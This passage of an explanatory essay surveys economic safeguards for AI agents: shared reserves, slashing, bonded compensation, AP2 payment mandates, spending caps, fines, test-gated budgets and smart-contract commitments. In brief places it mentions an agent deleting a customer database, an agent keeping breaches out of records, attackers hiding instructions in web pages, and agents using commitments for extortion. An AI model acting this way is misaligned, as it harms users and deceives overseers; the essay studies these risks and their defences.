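*G* is the sum of all the commitments. *H* measures how concentrated they are, and equals 1/*n* for *n* commitments of equal size.

Applying this to copies of one AI model is an inference, since Zhang and colleagues studied blockchain services and tested their model only on synthetic data. They attribute correlated failures to things that services share, such as an operator, a cloud company or a piece of software. Copies of an AI model share their weights, and usually the company's instructions and tools too. A faulty update reaches all of them, and an attacker who finds a trick that works on one copy can try it on the rest. Mistakes that depend on a particular user's request would be closer to independent. Neither paper estimates *ρ* for copies of an AI model, so the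 values below are only illustrations.

Suppose the email company has 100 open sessions, and each has a 5% chance of producing a valid claim. *G* is then 10 ETH, *H* is 0.01, and expected claims are 0.5 ETH, half of the reserve.

- If failures are independent, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 0.22 ETH. The chance of more than ten claims is about 1%, so the reserve looks adequate.
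- If *ρ* is 0.2, the expected claims are still 0.5 ETH, but the standard deviation is 0.99 ETH.
- If *ρ* is 1, there are no claims 95% of the time and 100 claims the other 5%. In the bad case, the reserve pays ten users and leaves 90 waiting.

Growth doesn't solve the problem when failures are correlated. With 10,000 sessions, the expected claims are 50 ETH, and the standard deviation is about 2 ETH if failures are independent but about 97 ETH if *ρ* is 0.2. A large company with independent failures could almost always pay by holding slightly more than its expected claims, but with correlated failures it would need several times as much.

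The company could give each session its own part of the reserve, so that no user's claim can take money meant for another. But 1 ETH divided among 100 sessions guarantees each user only 0.01 ETH, and guaranteeing each user 0.1 ETH would require 10 ETH. Dividing the money also doesn't make the agents any less likely to fail together. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues in which the services shared strong common risks, letting investors reuse their deposits multiplied their rewards by 2.47 and the average claims in the worst 1% of cases by 3.77.

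Commercial insurers face the same problem on a larger scale. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It identifies dependence on a few large models as the only truly new obstacle to insuring AI, because a failure at one model maker could produce claims from many policyholders at once. Insurance relies on largely independent losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) judges this risk low or manageable for now, since most deployments are narrow and insurers can exclude some losses, but expects that to change quickly as firms start to depend on the same few models.

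### Money that leaves before the penalty arrives

A deposit also fails to deter if its owner can withdraw it before the penalty is applied. *Too Late to Slash* (Chung and Liu-Zhang, 2026) shows how this could happen among validators, the parties that maintain many blockchains and forfeit a deposit if they sign conflicting versions of the record. In the attack it describes, validators first register their willingness to cheat, which the usual rule does not penalise. They cheat only if enough of them register to control which transactions go through, and they then block the penalties until they have withdrawn their deposits. The attack is idealised and needs a very large coalition. It works because the validators who would be punished also enforce the penalty, whereas a court could still act against them.

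An agent company that doesn't control the blockchain can't block a payout this way. It can retire its promise, but it can withdraw the reserve only after 30 days have passed and every open claim is settled. Users can challenge a session for only 30 days after its final hash or after the promise ends, whichever comes first, so a user who learns in the sixth week that the assistant emailed Bob has no claim.

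A dishonest company can also get its money out sooner by opening sessions under its own addresses, making its agent break the rule, and claiming the reserve before real users file claims. Hua and colleagues acknowledge this attack but argue that everyone can see an empty reserve, so a company can do it only once before losing its reputation. That is a weak deterrent if the company can return under a new name.

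### Repairing the damage before paying

Hua and colleagues' scheme pays a fixed sum for a broken rule, however much harm it did. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system, Recourse, that tries to pay for the harm itself. Recourse covers actions whose damage someone can largely repair, with a limited loss left over. It leaves fully reversible actions to ordinary undo functions. It excludes leaks of private data and irreversible payments, because nobody can set a credible limit on the loss beforehand. The email to Bob would probably be excluded if it contained private information.

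In the paper's main example, an agent deletes too many rows from a database. Before the agent can act, its operator registers which data the agent can touch, how to restore that data from a saved copy, and a formula for compensation based on lost rows and downtime. The payout can't exceed $1,000, and the operator posts a bond of $10,000. After the mistake, the software restores what it can, and the formula sets the payout for the rest. The claim succeeds automatically unless someone disputes it within a set period and posts a bond. Cases with incomplete or disputed evidence go to an arbitrator.

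Someone has to be willing to check claims. If both sides post equal bonds and costs are negligible, a challenger can expect to profit from disputing a claim only if they think it is more likely false than true. In a simulation, uncompensated harm was about five times as high without challengers as in the ordinary case.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the system on simulated database failures. Across ten sets of runs, it reduced uncompensated harm by 49.8% (±12.6 percentage points) compared with permission checks and local repair alone. In one setting with a published breakdown, slightly more than half of the reduction came from risky actions that the agent never carried out, and the rest came from payouts. A central platform that held the money and used the same formula did exactly as well. The blockchain's advantage is that no platform owner can refuse to pay.

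The shared bond had the same limit as the email company's reserve. It covered up to eight simultaneous claims but fell short at 16. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest making it large enough to cover about ten.

Recourse has not yet shown that it can settle claims automatically on real systems. Automatic settlement needs evidence that an outside infrastructure company, such as a database host, has signed or that anyone can check. In the tests with actual database and code-storage software, the operator's own program signed all the evidence, so under Recourse's rules those claims would go to arbitration.

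Its costs are also uncertain. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that an undisputed claim on Base would cost $278, or 28% of the maximum payout, including the one-time registration. They assume a transaction price thousands of times higher than Hua and colleagues paid on the same network. At the lower price, the same steps would cost about 3 cents, before any bonds or arbitration fees.

### A year's fees

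Most customers now depend on the contract they accepted when they signed up. Hua and colleagues report that OpenAI's business terms of May 2025 and Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025 both cap liability at twelve months of fees, with exceptions. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such terms, quotes Anthropic's clause, which limits damages to fees paid in the previous twelve months and rules out compensation for lost profits, lost data and the cost of a replacement service, again with exceptions.

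Under a cap like this, a business that pays $200 a month can recover at most $2,400, and only $200 if it signed up last month. To recover anything, the customer still has to show that the company is liable, perhaps using logs that the company holds. After the Replit agent deleted the database, the chief executive publicly promised the customer a refund, but Hua and colleagues point out that the refund was a matter of goodwill.

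The 0.1 ETH payout (about $270) can be much smaller than a year's fees ($2,400), but the user doesn't have to prove negligence or the size of the loss. For a minor breach, a quick $270 is probably worth more than the right to pursue a claim for $2,400. If an agent deletes a customer database, both sums may be trivial compared with the loss.

Liability caps also matter to the agent company, which often buys its model from someone else. Suppose it pays the model maker $500 a month, and a faulty update makes the assistant break its rule in all 100 sessions. If the company honours every claim, it pays about $27,000. Under a cap of twelve months' fees, it could recover at most $6,000 from the model maker, and the exclusions might reduce that to nothing. This gives the company good reason to keep its promises narrow and its reserve small.

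## Limits and penalties set by the operator

A deposit is forfeited after an agent breaks a rule. The agent's operator can also block an action before it happens by setting a permission limit, a rule that software outside the model enforces. If an agent may spend at most $200 and tries to pay $250, the payment does not go through.

For agents that handle money, the usual limits are:

- a spending cap, on each payment or on the total over a period
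- a list of allowed payees
- an expiring credential, such as a card number or key that stops working after an hour
- a signed purchase mandate, in which a person authorises certain purchases in a form that shops and payment companies can check

To deter an agent with a fine, an operator has to estimate how much the agent could gain and how often someone would catch it. A spending cap requires neither estimate, because it blocks any payment over the limit. It does so whether the agent would gain $1 or $1 million, and whether the cause is a mistake, a dishonest instruction or text that an attacker hid in a web page. The agent does not have to understand the cap, agree with it or care about money. Limits work only as well as operators implement them, as several incidents in 2026 showed.

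### Following one purchase through the checks

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes Google's format for signed mandates, announced in September 2025. Its designers assume that nobody can reliably stop attackers from slipping instructions to a language model, so they treat every agent, including the buyer's own, as a potential attacker. They require ordinary code, not a model, to carry out every check.

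In AP2's specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol*, a mandate has two linked parts. The checkout mandate lists what the agent may buy and goes to the shop. The payment mandate sets how much the agent may pay and to whom, and goes to the companies that handle the payment. If the user stays online, they approve the exact order. Otherwise, they sign an open mandate that contains only limits, and the agent later signs a closed mandate for a particular order.

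The example in AP2's *Payment Mandate* caps the payment at $200, names one shop and expires after an hour. The matching checkout mandate allows one pair of limited-edition sneakers in a women's size 9. The purchase then works as follows:

1. The agent drafts the two open mandates. A screen that no language model controls shows them to the user, who approves them, for example with a fingerprint. The signed mandates contain the agent's public key, so another agent cannot use them.
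2. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs an order for one pair at $199.
3. The agent signs its closed mandates, which include a fingerprint of that order.
4. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet that holds the user's card, checks the signatures, the expiry time, the amount and the shop. If everything matches, it issues a payment token for this order.
5. The shop checks that the item and quantity fit the user's mandate and that the fingerprint matches its current order.
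6. The shop's payment processor checks that the token belongs to the order and takes the payment. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt.

| What the agent tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| Pays $210 for the sneakers | The wallet refuses, because the price is above the cap |
| Pays $199 to a different shop | The wallet refuses, because the shop is not on the list |
| Orders a size 8 | The shop refuses, because the item is not on the list |
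| Orders two pairs at $99 each | The shop refuses, because the quantity is wrong |
| Pays for the right order two hours later | The wallet refuses, because the mandate has expired |

After a refusal, the shop or the wallet can ask the user to come back and approve the order in person.

### What the checks depend on

The $200 cap applies to each payment. If the agent uses the same mandate for two $199 orders within the hour, each order passes every check in the table, and together they cost $398. AP2 forbids this unless the agent has received a receipt rejecting the earlier order. The wallet and the payment companies may refuse the second payment but do not have to. The protection therefore depends largely on the company that runs the agent, which should let ordinary code, not the model, decide when to use the agent's signing key.

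For repeat purchases, a user can set a total budget, such as $1,000, and a frequency, such as once a month for up to 12 months. Someone then has to record each payment, because the mandate alone does not show how much of the budget is left.

Unclear units can also lead to the wrong spending limit. AP2 defines the cap on a single payment in cents, and its full example writes $200 as 20000, but a shorter example beside the definition uses 100.50. The definition of the total budget gives no unit. A developer who writes a $200 cap as 200 would authorise only $2, and software that reads 20000 as dollars would allow $20,000.

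The user also has to trust whoever runs the approval screen. In one arrangement, an outside issuer, such as a bank, gives the user a credential to sign with. In another, the agent company signs on the user's behalf, and the shop and wallet rely on the company's word that it asked the user. AP2 lets one company fill several or all of the roles. A company that supplies the agent, the approval screen and the wallet would be checking its own agent, although its checks would still run outside the model.

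The protocol is new. In April 2026, Google gave it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure logins. Lumar (2026), which assesses how ready websites are for AI agents, listed early pilots in July but no verified production use by third parties.

### What a limit leaves open

To enforce a limit, code must be able to detect a forbidden action when the agent attempts it. Code can check whether a payee is on a list but not whether the agent chose well, so limits only cap how much a bad choice can cost. For example, an agent that may spend $200 at any of ten shops can pay $199 for sneakers that another of the ten sells for $150.

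AP2 gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. A program can easily check the number of tickets and the price. To enforce "near the main stage", someone would have to list the acceptable tickets in advance or define a new kind of limit with its own checking program. Otherwise the agent could spend $1,000 on two seats at the back.

The gap matters more in agreements between agents, because limits prevent actions and most agreements need the other side to do something. In the translation job, the client's operator can cap spending at $100 and put the worker on the list of allowed payees. The client's agent can still pay for an empty file or refuse to pay for a good translation. The worker's operator can control which files its agent opens and whom it emails, but such rules can't ensure an accurate English translation.

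A limit can cause a breach. If an agent with a $100 spending cap promises to pay a worker $150, the worker may learn about the cap only when the payment fails.

A purchase mandate also permits the agent to buy without obliging it to. It shows the shop that the user has authorised the agent to buy the sneakers, but the agent can let the hour pass without buying anything. The shop commits itself further, because signing the order signals that it will fulfil it. If the shop never ships the sneakers, the signed mandates and receipts provide evidence of what each side agreed, but AP2 leaves others to settle the dispute.

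### Making a private limit count for someone else

Suppose a buyer's agent tells a seller that it cannot spend more than $80 on a used bicycle, and the seller wants $100. If the seller believes this and values the bicycle at less than $80, accepting $80 is better than losing the sale. But any buyer's agent could say the same, whatever its actual limit, so the seller has little reason to believe it without evidence.

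The seller usually can't check the spending cap an operator has set for its agent. In AP2, the cap is in the payment mandate, which goes to the payment companies, and the agent shows each party only the limits that party needs to see. Hiding the cap helps a buyer who would pay more than the asking price, but not one who wants to prove that it can't pay more. A shop that processes its own payments would see the cap.

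The buyer's operator could publish its agent's $80 limit. If a smart contract holds the agent's money and enforces the limit, the seller can read the rule in the contract. If the operator enforces the limit on its own computers, attested hardware can sign a fingerprint of the program that checks payments and of its $80 setting.

Neither method shows what the limit will be tomorrow. The mandates offered by the payments company Dakota, for example, let a recognised signer change the amounts later. A buyer with this power can raise the cap to $100 as soon as the seller refuses $80. If an increase takes a week to take effect and the seller wants to sell today, the seller can rely on the $80 cap. The delay must outlast the deal, so a two-day delay would not protect either party to a one-week translation job. An administrator who can replace the whole contract, as with the published ERC-8183 code,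 can also remove the delay.

Which changes to a limit are worth delaying depends on who is relying on it. The bicycle seller needs to know that the cap will not go up, while a worker who has delivered a translation needs to know that the client will not lower the cap or remove the worker from the list of payees. Dakota always lets a signer remove payees, because removal can only reduce what the agent spends. That makes sense for the owner of the money but leaves the worker at risk of not being paid, so the worker would be better off with escrow.

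Adding a payee can raise spending even if the existing budgets stay the same. In Dakota's system each payee can have its own budget, so with budgets of $100 each, a fourth payee would raise the possible total from $300 to $400. Any change that adds a payee must therefore leave the mandate with an overall limit on the amount or number of payments.

Even a fixed, visible cap doesn't limit spending from other accounts. The buyer could pay $80 from the capped wallet and the other $20 from a different one. An operator can make a promise to pay believable by locking up one sum of money, but to do the same for a promise not to spend, it would have to show that the limit covers every account its principal could use.

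A firm limit can also hurt the side that sets it. If the seller won't go below $90 and the buyer's limit is lower, the buyer loses a bicycle for which it would otherwise have paid $100. If an operator has to wait a week to change a limit, it can't fix a badly chosen one any sooner.

### Fines, smaller budgets and suspensions

After an agent breaks a rule, its operator can fine it, cut its budget, suspend it or revoke its access to a tool. A fine deters further breaches only if it affects the agent's choices or its principal's. The other penalties also limit what the agent can do, so they have some effect even on an agent indifferent to punishment.

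Suppose an agent wastes its entire $1,000 budget every month. If its operator halves the budget after each bad month, the agent loses $1,000, then $500, then $250 and so on, but never more than $2,000 in total. If the operator only records a fine and leaves the budget alone, an agent that is indifferent to fines loses another $1,000 every month.

Suspension works less well when an operator runs many copies of one agent, because the other copies may have the same fault. If a platform suspends an outside company's agent, the company can register again under a new name unless the platform knows who it is. The penalty may also be small. By the counts of Jin and colleagues, a month's suspension would cost the average x402 seller on Base about $7.60 at most.

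### Models that can punish one another

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested whether language models would join a group that could punish them. They adapted an experiment that Gürerk and colleagues ran with people in 2006. Seven agents using the same model played 15 rounds, each with three steps:

1. Each agent joins either a group with sanctions or a group without them.
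2. Each agent has 20 tokens and chooses how many to contribute to its group's pot. The pot grows by 60%, and the members split it equally, whatever each contributed.
3. In the group with sanctions, each member can spend up to 20 more tokens on the others. A token spent on a reward gives the recipient one token, and a token spent on a punishment takes three away.

If all seven join the group with sanctions, contribute everything and never punish, each ends the round with 52 tokens, compared with 40 if nobody contributes or punishes.

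In a group of seven, a contributor gets back only about 0.23 of each token it puts in. If the other six give 20 tokens each, an agent therefore gains about 15.4 tokens by giving nothing instead of 20. Each token another member spends on punishing it takes away three. If all six spend one token each, the agent loses 18 and would have done better to contribute. If only five do, it loses 15 and is still slightly better off than if it had contributed. But every member would prefer to leave the punishing to the others, so enforcement is also a cooperation problem.

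The agents could not talk to each other. Each saw its own last five rounds and what everyone had done, under identities that changed every round. The prompts did not suggest a goal or a norm to follow. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran the game five times with each model, except for o1-preview and the high-effort version of o3-mini, which they ran once because of the cost.

| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Choices of the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Average payoff per round |
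|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
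| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 39.8 |
| People (Gürerk and colleagues) | 18.3 | 92.9% in the final rounds | 1.66 | not given |

The o1 and o3-mini models, which reason at length before answering, contributed less than the other four. o1-mini contributed five tokens or fewer 69% of the time. In one published explanation, it reasoned that the group without sanctions could not enforce cooperation, so it would earn the most by contributing nothing. If joining a scheme with penalties is voluntary, an agent that intends to cheat can avoid the penalties by staying out. An operator can prevent this by making the scheme compulsory.

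Compulsory membership might not be enough to raise contributions. At medium effort, o3-mini joined the group with sanctions every time, but its contributions stayed close to ten tokens, apparently because it followed a fixed rule.

People punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite. This may have helped some models, because each punishment token costs the group four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target. GPT-4o, which used almost no punishment, contributed less than Llama but earned more. The high-effort o3-mini had the highest ratio of punishments to rewards among the models. It earned an average of 37 tokens, less than the 40 it would have received if nobody had contributed or punished, though this result comes from a single run.

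The experiment does not establish that sanctions caused the cooperation. Each model chose its own group, and a model inclined to contribute may also be inclined to choose the group with sanctions. The experiment did not test the same models without the option of sanctions. The finding about reasoning is also narrow, since all five reasoning versions were OpenAI models from early 2025 or before. But it held when the researchers changed the game's parameters and the wording of the prompt in tests with Llama and o1-mini. The newer models in the study by Tewolde and colleagues also mostly defected in the bare game.

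A different experiment, by the economist Elinor Ostrom, suggests that sanctions can matter a great deal. People who could not communicate achieved 37% of the possible gains from a shared resource, while those who communicated repeatedly and agreed on penalties themselves achieved 97% to 100%. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) reports that Dante repeated the experiment in 2025 with five language-model agents. The agents achieved 100% when they had both agreements and sanctions, but failed when they could only communicate.

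### What a fine means to a model that owns nothing

A fine changes a number in a record. It can influence a model's choice only if the model's training or instructions make that number matter. Let *w* be the weight the model gives to a dollar of its balance compared with a dollar of whatever else it is pursuing. The deposit condition then becomes

*w* × *q* × *d* > *g*.

In the file exchange, where *g* is 1 and the chance of detection is 50%, the fine must exceed 2 if *w* is 1 and 20 if *w* is 0.1. If *w* is zero, no fine is large enough.

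In many experiments, the researchers set how much weight models give to points by telling them to maximise their points. In the study by Tewolde and colleagues, models with that instruction usually cooperated once they had signed a good contract. But in CT-Bench, contracts that put points at stake barely reduced the share of broken promises, even though the prompt told the models to be selfish. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave the models no goal, and the average contribution ranged from 5.4 to 18.7 tokens. Without instructions, it is hard to predict how much a given model values a token.

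An operator can raise *w* by telling an agent to treat its balance as its own money. This costs nothing, but outsiders cannot normally see the instruction, and the operator can delete it.

A penalty can have a more lasting effect if it is applied during training. Christoffersen and colleagues, for example, subtracted contract payments from each agent's reward while it was learning, so a penalty changed the agent's later behaviour. After training, a fine no longer changes the weights, so it affects a deployed model only if the model learned to avoid fines in general and can tell that one is likely.

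A high *w* has drawbacks too. An agent protecting its balance might refuse to spend $20 on data it needs. It also gains as much by keeping a breach out of the records as by not committing one.

When an outside platform imposes the fine, the principal loses money whether or not the fine affects the model's behavior, so the original deposit condition still applies to the principal. If cheating on a translation saves the principal $60 and the platform catches half of all cheats, a fine above $120 gives the principal a reason to change the agent's instructions. But the principal first has to notice the fines and find their cause, and the agent may break more rules in the meantime.

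If a company fines its own agent, the money stays inside the company, so the fine gives the company no incentive to prevent breaches. The money also stays with one owner when that owner funds both copies of an agent in a deal.

### Budgets that depend on test results

An operator could also base an agent's limits on how reliably it has behaved in tests. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes this because companies tend to give agents authority based on benchmarks of their capabilities. In Baxi's earlier work, a model's capability was a poor predictor of how well it followed rules under pressure.

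Baxi uses three tests, each scored from 0 to 1. The first measures whether the agent follows its instructions as the tester compresses the text it works from, using only its worst result as the score. The second measures whether it resists invented facts over a five-turn conversation. The third measures how it responds to conflicting evidence and pressure from made-up authorities in ethical dilemmas.

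Each of the three scores qualifies the agent for a tier, and the lowest of those tiers applies. The bottom tier covers small tasks that someone has approved in advance. Higher tiers allow the agent to accept contracts, then to negotiate them by itself, then to create and direct other agents, and finally to modify itself, with a larger budget ceiling at each tier. An agent that hands work to another agent is liable for the result, and a chain of agents can do only what its lowest-ranked member may do.

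Suppose the thresholds for the first three tiers are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on every test. An agent that scores 0.95, 0.9 and 0.7 is in tier 2, because its lowest score determines its tier. The scores shrink over time by a factor of e^(−λ*t*), where *t* is the time since the last test. If λ is 0.01 per day, the 0.7 falls below 0.6 after about 15 days, which moves the agent down to tier 1, and below 0.4 after about 56 days. The agent can retake the tests to regain its tier. It also faces random checks, which are more frequent in higher tiers.

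This exponential decay is fastest at the start and then slows, although Baxi writes that it starts slowly and accelerates. In the example, the scores lose 26% of their original value in the first 30 days and another 19% in the next 30. A designer who wants test scores to keep most of their value for a while would need a different formula.

The design has larger problems:

- A change to the model's weights cancels its certification, but the fingerprint that detects the change covers only the weights and architecture. Two copies with the same weights could share a certificate even if one of them has been told to cheat.
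- On the ethical test, an agent scores zero unless it changes its position or becomes clearly less confident. An agent that rightly refuses to give way to a fake authority could therefore end up in the lowest tier.
- The system admits only tasks whose success a program can verify, which would probably exclude the translation job.

Baxi proves that an agent's exposure, meaning the total penalties on its open contracts, never exceeds the ceiling for its tier. This follows almost directly from the assumption that the system enforces the ceiling. The proof doesn't cover contracts that are already open when an agent's tier falls. If an agent takes on $900 of possible penalties under a $1,000 ceiling and then drops to a tier with a $100 ceiling, its exposure is still $900 unless someone cancels contracts. The ceiling also limits only contract penalties, which can be much smaller than the harm an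 agent does.

Baxi has run each of the three tests on seven to nine models. The economy that would use the scores is a formal design. Its theorems describe how it would behave if its assumptions held, and are not evidence from agents spending money.

### Separating those who make the rules from those who enforce them

So far, one operator has written the rules, enforced them and judged breaches. This is awkward when agents belong to different companies, because no operator can give orders to another company's agent. In Ruan and Zhang's design, agents propose rules and vote on them, and the resulting smart contracts set each agent's tasks, budget and deadlines. Ordinary software then carries out the work within those contracts. People judge disputes, and every agent has a registered human owner who bears its penalties and receives its rewards.

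People set the minimum deposits, the minimum turnout for a valid vote and the conditions under which the system freezes an agent's work, and the agents cannot change these rules. The agents choose the work and set budgets, deadlines and quality standards for particular jobs, but they do not decide how the system evaluates them. If the human judges fail to act, software can still halt suspicious work, and an agent that performs badly gradually loses reputation and gets fewer tasks.

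Ruan and Zhang have some reason to let agents write rules. Ostrom found that groups of people complied better with rules they had made themselves than with identical rules imposed from outside. It is an open question whether this holds for language models, which may have no sense of having made a rule.

Because penalties reach the owner, the design relies on most owners being reasonable and keeping their agents in line, rather than on a model acting to protect its own balance. An owner who gains more from an agent's rule-breaking than the penalty costs has no reason to keep the agent in line. The parties also have to trust four kinds of official agents that register members, run the debates, inspect the process and turn agreed rules into code. These agents cannot vote or hold deposits, and their powers have fixed limits, but the participants do not choose them. Ruan and Zhang leave elections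 for these posts to future work.

They describe a pre-registered experiment with 50 to 1,000 agents that draw on a shared pool of resources. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), a longer working paper, applies the same separation to whole businesses run by agents. It adds attested hardware for the work and independent checks before any irreversible action. Agents that break the rules forfeit deposits and have payments suspended. The paper's main case, a settlement of payments across several countries, exists only as a design, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. Ruan works for the NetX Foundation, which has a commercial interest in the proposal because the system would use NetX's own token for deposits and penalties.

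## Contracts used to extort, collude or exclude

The bicycle buyer whose agent provably cannot spend more than $80 saves $20 at the seller's expense. Other commitments do more damage. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that ransomware works better if the attacker can bind itself to restore the victim's files after payment, and that agents that can make credible threats can use them for extortion.

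### Committing first in two games

In the file exchange, committing first helps both sides. If A publishes a contract that sends A's file only if B commits to sending its own, both get a payoff of 2 instead of 1.

Suppose two agents have to split 10 units. The proposer offers the responder a whole number of units. If the responder accepts, they split the units that way, and if it rejects, both get nothing. A responder that only wants units accepts an offer of 1, because the alternative is 0, so the proposer keeps 9. But if the responder first publishes a contract that rejects any offer under 9, the proposer gets 1 by offering 9 and nothing by offering less, so it offers 9.

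| | Without a contract | With a contract | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| File exchange | 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 | Rises from 2 to 4 |
| Split of 10 units | Proposer 9, responder 1 | Proposer 1, responder 9 | Stays at 10 |

The responder's contract moves 8 units from one side to the other without creating any value, and it can also destroy value. If the proposer misreads the contract and offers 5, the contract rejects the offer, although both sides would have preferred 5 to nothing. The program has no way to relent at that point, as a person could.

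Even in the file exchange, whoever commits first can impose a lopsided outcome. For example, A's contract could cooperate 51% of the time if B commits to cooperating, and always defect otherwise. B would still do better by accepting, averaging 1.02 instead of the 1 it would get by refusing, while A would average 2.49.

### Contracts that respond to other contracts

*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) models this kind of commitment. It represents a game as a tree in which each branching point belongs to one player and each end has a payoff for every player. Players solve the game by working backwards from the last moves. A smart contract cuts off some of its owner's branches. The responder's contract, for example, cuts off "accept" after every offer below 9. Choosing a contract becomes an extra move at the top of the tree, and the players solve the larger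 tree in the same way.

*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) gives an example of extortion by contract. One player holds a coin and chooses whether to give it to a second player, who can then destroy them both. Without contracts, the holder keeps the coin, because the second player would not destroy itself over a coin. If the second player has already published a contract that automatically destroys them both unless it gets the coin, the holder hands it over.

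The holder can defend itself by committing, before the other player does, to keep the coin whatever happens. The other player then gains nothing from its contract, which would only destroy them both.

A contract can also make its owner's moves depend on what contract, if any, the other side publishes. Suppose the proposer in the split publishes first, with a contract that offers 1 unit to a responder without a contract and nothing to a responder with one. The responder then does best by publishing no contract, and the proposer keeps 9. Whichever side commits first therefore gets 9.

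When two players commit to contracts in turn and can see every move, the first to commit can force any outcome that their contracts could jointly produce, as long as it can threaten the other with something worse. Landis and Schwartzbach call this use of contracts a Stackelberg attack, after the economist who in 1934 modelled a firm that commits to its plan before its rival responds. Going first never hurts, because a player can always publish an empty contract.

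Landis and Schwartzbach note that a coercive contract can demand that the other side publish one exact text and punish anything else. The contract therefore doesn't have to understand the other side's code. Exact matching is a fragile basis for cooperation between strangers, but it works well for coercion because the attacker supplies the text. More transparency can also help a coercer. Lin and colleagues cite a result that letting agents simulate each other can make them worse off by enabling new threats.

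### How hard it is to find the best contract

Without contracts, a game in which every move is visible can be solved in time proportional to the size of its tree. Contracts make the tree much larger, because a contract can cut the original tree in exponentially many ways, and each additional contract multiplies the possibilities again. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach looked for ways to avoid searching the whole enlarged tree.

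| Players who can commit | Moves | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Two | All visible | Fast: time grows with the tree's size times its number of endings |
| Three | All visible | They conjecture that it is NP-complete |
| One | Some hidden | NP-complete with three players |
| *k* | Some hidden | At least as hard as the *k*th level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| Unlimited | All visible | PSPACE-hard |

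A computer can quickly check a proposed answer to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. The polynomial hierarchy sorts problems into levels that computer scientists believe get progressively harder, and PSPACE-hard problems are at least as hard as any problem in it.

The hardness proof for the one-contract case turns a logic circuit into a game. The committing player sets each input to true or false by cutting moves from the game, and the other players' best moves compute the output. The committing player gets a good payoff only if some choice of inputs makes the output true, so a fast way to find the best contract would also be a fast way to solve circuit satisfiability, a problem with no known fast algorithm.

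These are worst-case results, and small games are still easy to solve. The results matter most to designers of markets with many agents, who may have no practical way to check their markets for such attacks. An attacker's task is easier because it needs to find only one profitable threat, not the best one.

### When the order decides the result

Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if its equilibrium payoffs stay the same when players can commit, in any order. They tested two published escrow designs for a sale and found that only one was resilient.

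In the vulnerable design, the seller first publishes a file's fingerprint, and each side puts up a deposit. If the buyer disputes the delivery, the contract compares the file with the fingerprint. A buyer who disputes a correct file loses its deposit. Suppose the file is worth $150 to the buyer, the price is $100 and each deposit is $20. An honest sale leaves the buyer $50 better off.

The seller can commit first to sending a wrong file unless the buyer commits to disputing the right one. If the buyer refuses, it gets its money back and gains nothing. If it complies, it loses its deposit but still gains $30, so complying is the better choice. The seller gets $100 with or without the attack, so the attack harms the buyer without earning the seller anything. The proof assumes that a seller will choose to harm the buyer when it loses nothing by doing so.

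The attack works only if the buyer can commit too. Otherwise, the buyer would accept a correct file when it arrived, whatever the seller demanded beforehand. Having a commitment device therefore leaves this buyer worse off, unless it can commit first.

In the resilient design, an outside judge settles disputes and sometimes makes mistakes. The seller could therefore lose the sale in a false dispute, so it has no reason to provoke one.

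Landis and Schwartzbach also prove that a game that is safe when several players can commit remains safe when fewer can, so a market can restrict who may commit without creating new attacks. Allowing one more player to commit may or may not help. In one of their three-player examples, an attacker's threat depends on what a third player will later do. The third player can defeat the threat by committing to a different action if it commits first, but not if it commits last.

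If two players commit simultaneously, neither has the advantage of going first. For two players, Bastianello and Ismail prove a result much like the folk theorem for programs. In the split, each player can guarantee itself only 0, so any division can be stable. The players can also deadlock. If the responder's contract rejects anything under 9 and the proposer's never offers more than 5, both get nothing.

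Contracts that take effect only if both sides accept them give better protection. The proposer would refuse a contract that gave the responder 9, because the proposer can keep 9 without a contract. Both players would sign the contract in the file exchange. However, an agent could first commit to signing only its own draft. This might give it nearly all the gains from cooperating, as the sole right to propose a contract does.

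### Whoever orders the transactions

The rules for adding transactions to a blockchain determine whose contract comes first. *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (2023) assumes that the order is random, but in practice the block producer, which assembles the next batch of transactions, may choose it. In the split, going first is worth 9 units and going second is worth 1, so each agent would pay up to 8 to go first. A block producer that sells first place could collect most of what the winner extorts.

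Sun and colleagues note that a block producer can simulate different transaction orders to find the most profitable one. Blockchain researchers call this profit maximal extractable value. If an agent's contract will pay up to $110 for a token that costs $100, the producer can buy the token first and sell it to the agent for $110. In an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, someone who sees all the bids can insert a fake one just below the top. If the two highest real bids are $100 and $60, a fake bid of $99 raises the price from $60 to $99.

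A go-between that gives agents random signals can also take bribes. In one example, two drivers approach a crossing and the go-between signals each to go fast, go cautiously or stop. A driver gets 4.33 points on average by obeying the random signals, but 7 by always going fast while the other stops. That driver could offer a bribe of up to 2.67 points to rig the signals, and the other driver could not detect this from any single signal.

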